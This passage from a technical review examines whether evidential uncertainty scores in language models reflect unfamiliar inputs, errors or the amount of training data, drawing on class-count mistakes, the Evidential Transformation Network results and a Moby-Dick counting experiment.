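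| Mathematics | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

With the correct number of classes, vacuity was only slightly better than chance on the easy science questions. The CommonsenseQA comparison is less clean, because those questions have five options and McNamara had to drop the ones whose answer was E. The original code already scored the mathematics questions with four classes, so the five-class figures in that row come from introducing the same mistake deliberately to test its effect.

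The corrected results are more plausible. ARC questions closely resemble those in OpenBookQA, so a good uncertainty score perhaps shouldn't separate them, while mathematics is a larger change of subject. The four datasets looked almost equally unfamiliar when the number of classes was wrong. In the corrected results, the bottleneck's advantage over the standard loss also disappears on mathematics and CommonsenseQA. But each corrected figure comes from a single training run, and the two implementations differed by up to 0.14 for the same method.

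This doesn't show that the bottleneck fails at calibration, since McNamara's own runs had competitive accuracy and calibration error. The same setting appears in other research code, from which Li and colleagues seem to have inherited it, and they used it for every method they compared.

More spurious classes can make the problem larger. In another test, McNamara added classes with no evidence to the unfamiliar questions only. The AUROC rose from 0.581 with four classes to 0.851 with five and 0.926 with eight, although the model's outputs for the real options did not change. Adding the same empty classes to both sets left the AUROC at 0.581.

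Even a correctly coded monitor with a fixed vacuity threshold can flag a question just because it has an extra answer option. If a four-option question has S = 10, its vacuity is 0.40, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.42 accepts it. Adding a fifth option that gets no evidence raises the vacuity to 5/11, or 0.45, and the monitor flags the question. McNamara recommends comparing vacuity only between inputs with the same number of classes. The tests of the bottleneck do not show how a threshold chosen on OpenBookQA would perform on other questions.

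### A scale factor learned after training

Fine-tuning can damage a model that already works well. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small network that rescales its raw outputs.

A trained model's raw outputs can't serve directly as evidence, because ordinary training fixes only the differences between them. Raw outputs of 5, 0, 0 and 0 for four letters give the first letter a softmax probability of 0.98, and so do 0, −5, −5 and −5. If we apply softplus to each output and add 1, their sum, S, is 11.1 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Chun and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that the correction must vary from input to input.

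Their added network takes the model's last internal state and outputs a gamma distribution over a positive scale factor A. With raw outputs z, the Dirichlet parameters are

α = softplus(Az) + b,

where b is a learned constant that is the same for every class. A positive scale factor doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the model's answer stays the same. The method averages the predictions over 20 draws of A, which takes little time because the large model runs only once. A scale factor cannot correct every case, however. If the largest raw output is 0, as in the second example, it stays at 0 whatever A is.

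The training target is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10,000 for the correct answer and 1 for the others. This target is fixed, like those Shen and colleagues analysed, so a large S doesn't indicate many training examples.

Chun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the ordinary way on RACE, which contains reading comprehension questions, or on OpenBookQA. They then trained the added network on the validation questions. As unfamiliar inputs, they used MMLU questions on mathematics, computer science and other subjects. All of these questions have four options, which avoids the mismatch in vacuity. The table gives AUROC values from the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026). The evidence score is S for detecting errors and mutual information for detecting unfamiliar questions.

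| Method and score | Errors, RACE | Errors, OpenBookQA | RACE against MMLU | OpenBookQA against MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, highest probability | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.835 |
| Dropout, highest probability | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| Bottleneck, highest probability | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.828 |
| Bottleneck, evidence score | 0.772 | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.679 |
| Added network, highest probability | 0.850 | 0.832 | 0.876 | 0.871 |
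| Added network, evidence score | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.814 | 0.853 |

The added network detected unfamiliar questions slightly better than the ordinary model, with a clearer gain on OpenBookQA. The results for detecting errors were mixed, and on RACE the ordinary model's highest probability did better. In every column, the added network's own highest probability beat its evidence score, so a monitor using S or mutual information would have done worse than one using only the predicted probability.

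The results on Gemma-2-9B, another language model, were more favourable. The added network's highest probability detected errors on RACE with an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.894 for the ordinary model. On OpenBookQA, an ensemble of three networks did better than both, with 0.880 against 0.827 for the added network. Some of the figures for OpenBookQA against MMLU, including the ordinary model's, are identical to two decimal places in the Llama and Gemma tables, so at least one table probably contains a copying error.

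The added network beats the ordinary model on both datasets when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which Chun and colleagues prefer. But this measure is computed with correct answers as the positive class. About 90% of the answers on RACE are correct, so a random ordering would score about 0.90. The added network scored 0.976 and the ordinary model 0.971, a small difference.

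The comparison with the bottleneck is also not quite fair. Li and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning on a full training set, but here it was fine-tuned only on the validation questions. Its accuracy fell to 86.0% on RACE and 81.6% on OpenBookQA, compared with 89.5% and 87.1% for the ordinary model. The added network preserved its model's accuracy, at 89.7% and 88.8%, which is a practical advantage regardless of what the score measures.

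In the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are empirical rather than theoretical. They also suggest that a single scale factor may be enough because of limits in evidential training. The tests cover both errors and unfamiliar inputs, but again they measure only how well uncertainty ranks examples. Chun and colleagues did not choose a threshold on RACE and then test it on MMLU, which an engineer would have to do.

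### Counting how often a context occurred

The tests so far compare scores with errors or with a change of dataset. To check whether evidence reflects the amount of training data, we need to know how much data each prediction is based on. Wang trained small models to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the preceding eight, so a program can count exactly how often each eight-character string occurs in the roughly one million training characters.

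The main models have separate outputs for the predicted probabilities m and the total S, with α = Sm. This removes the limit on confident predictions with little evidence, since S can be small even when one probability is close to 1. But separate outputs don't determine what S measures, so Wang also trained a version with the true counts as labels for S. The labels covered 80% of the distinct contexts, and the tests used the other 20%.

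One test used 204 pairs of contexts for which an ordinary model predicted the same character with nearly the same confidence. In each pair, one context had occurred at most twice in training and the other at least 20 times. If S reflects the amount of data, it should be higher for the more frequent context.

| Training | Pairs ranked correctly | Rank correlation of S with count | AUROC for unseen contexts |
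|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, nothing on S | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Evidential loss, separate S | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Evidential loss, α = evidence + 1 | 0.55 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary loss, count labels for S | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The rank correlation controls for the model's confidence. Without count labels, S was almost unrelated to the amount of data, including in the usual evidential design. This agrees with the proofs about training on single outcomes. With the labels, the model learned a signal that carried over to contexts whose counts it had never been given. Entropy detected unseen contexts no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), because a new string can be as predictable as an old one.

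Even with count labels, S was not a calibrated count. Always guessing the average count gave a smaller error than the model did, because most contexts occur only a few times. The model was better at separating rare contexts from frequent ones. Adding count labels to the evidential loss instead of the ordinary one worked poorly, and giving them more weight improved S but made the predictions worse. At the highest weight tested, accuracy fell to 34%, compared with 48% for the ordinary loss with count labels.

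These are tiny models trained on one novel, and an eight-character string is a crude measure of what a language model has learned. A large model may have learned a fact from many differently worded sentences, none of which matches the current context. The experiment shows that a test against known counts can fail while the predictions are good, but not that S is equally uninformative in a fine-tuned Llama.

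Earlier work suggests that errors may explain the score instead. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the total evidence could sometimes be used to distinguish classes, especially in BERT-type language models, which read text rather than generate it. They attribute this to misclassification bias and suspect that the KL penalty mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

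Wang also tested whether the count-trained score could be used to choose which predictions to withhold. Wang sorted the predictions from most to least certain, computed the error rate above every possible cut-off, and averaged those rates. The average was 0.283 when sorting by entropy and 0.515 when sorting by vacuity. The model was wrong 51.7% of the time overall, so sorting by vacuity was practically no better than sorting at random. Combining the two scores didn't help, and the mixture that performed best on validation data gave vacuity no weight.

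The score detected unfamiliar contexts but was useless for predicting errors. Many characters are hard to predict no matter how often the preceding string has occurred, and 56% of the model's errors were in contexts that appeared in its training data. A monitor that flagged exactly the unseen contexts would have missed all of these errors.
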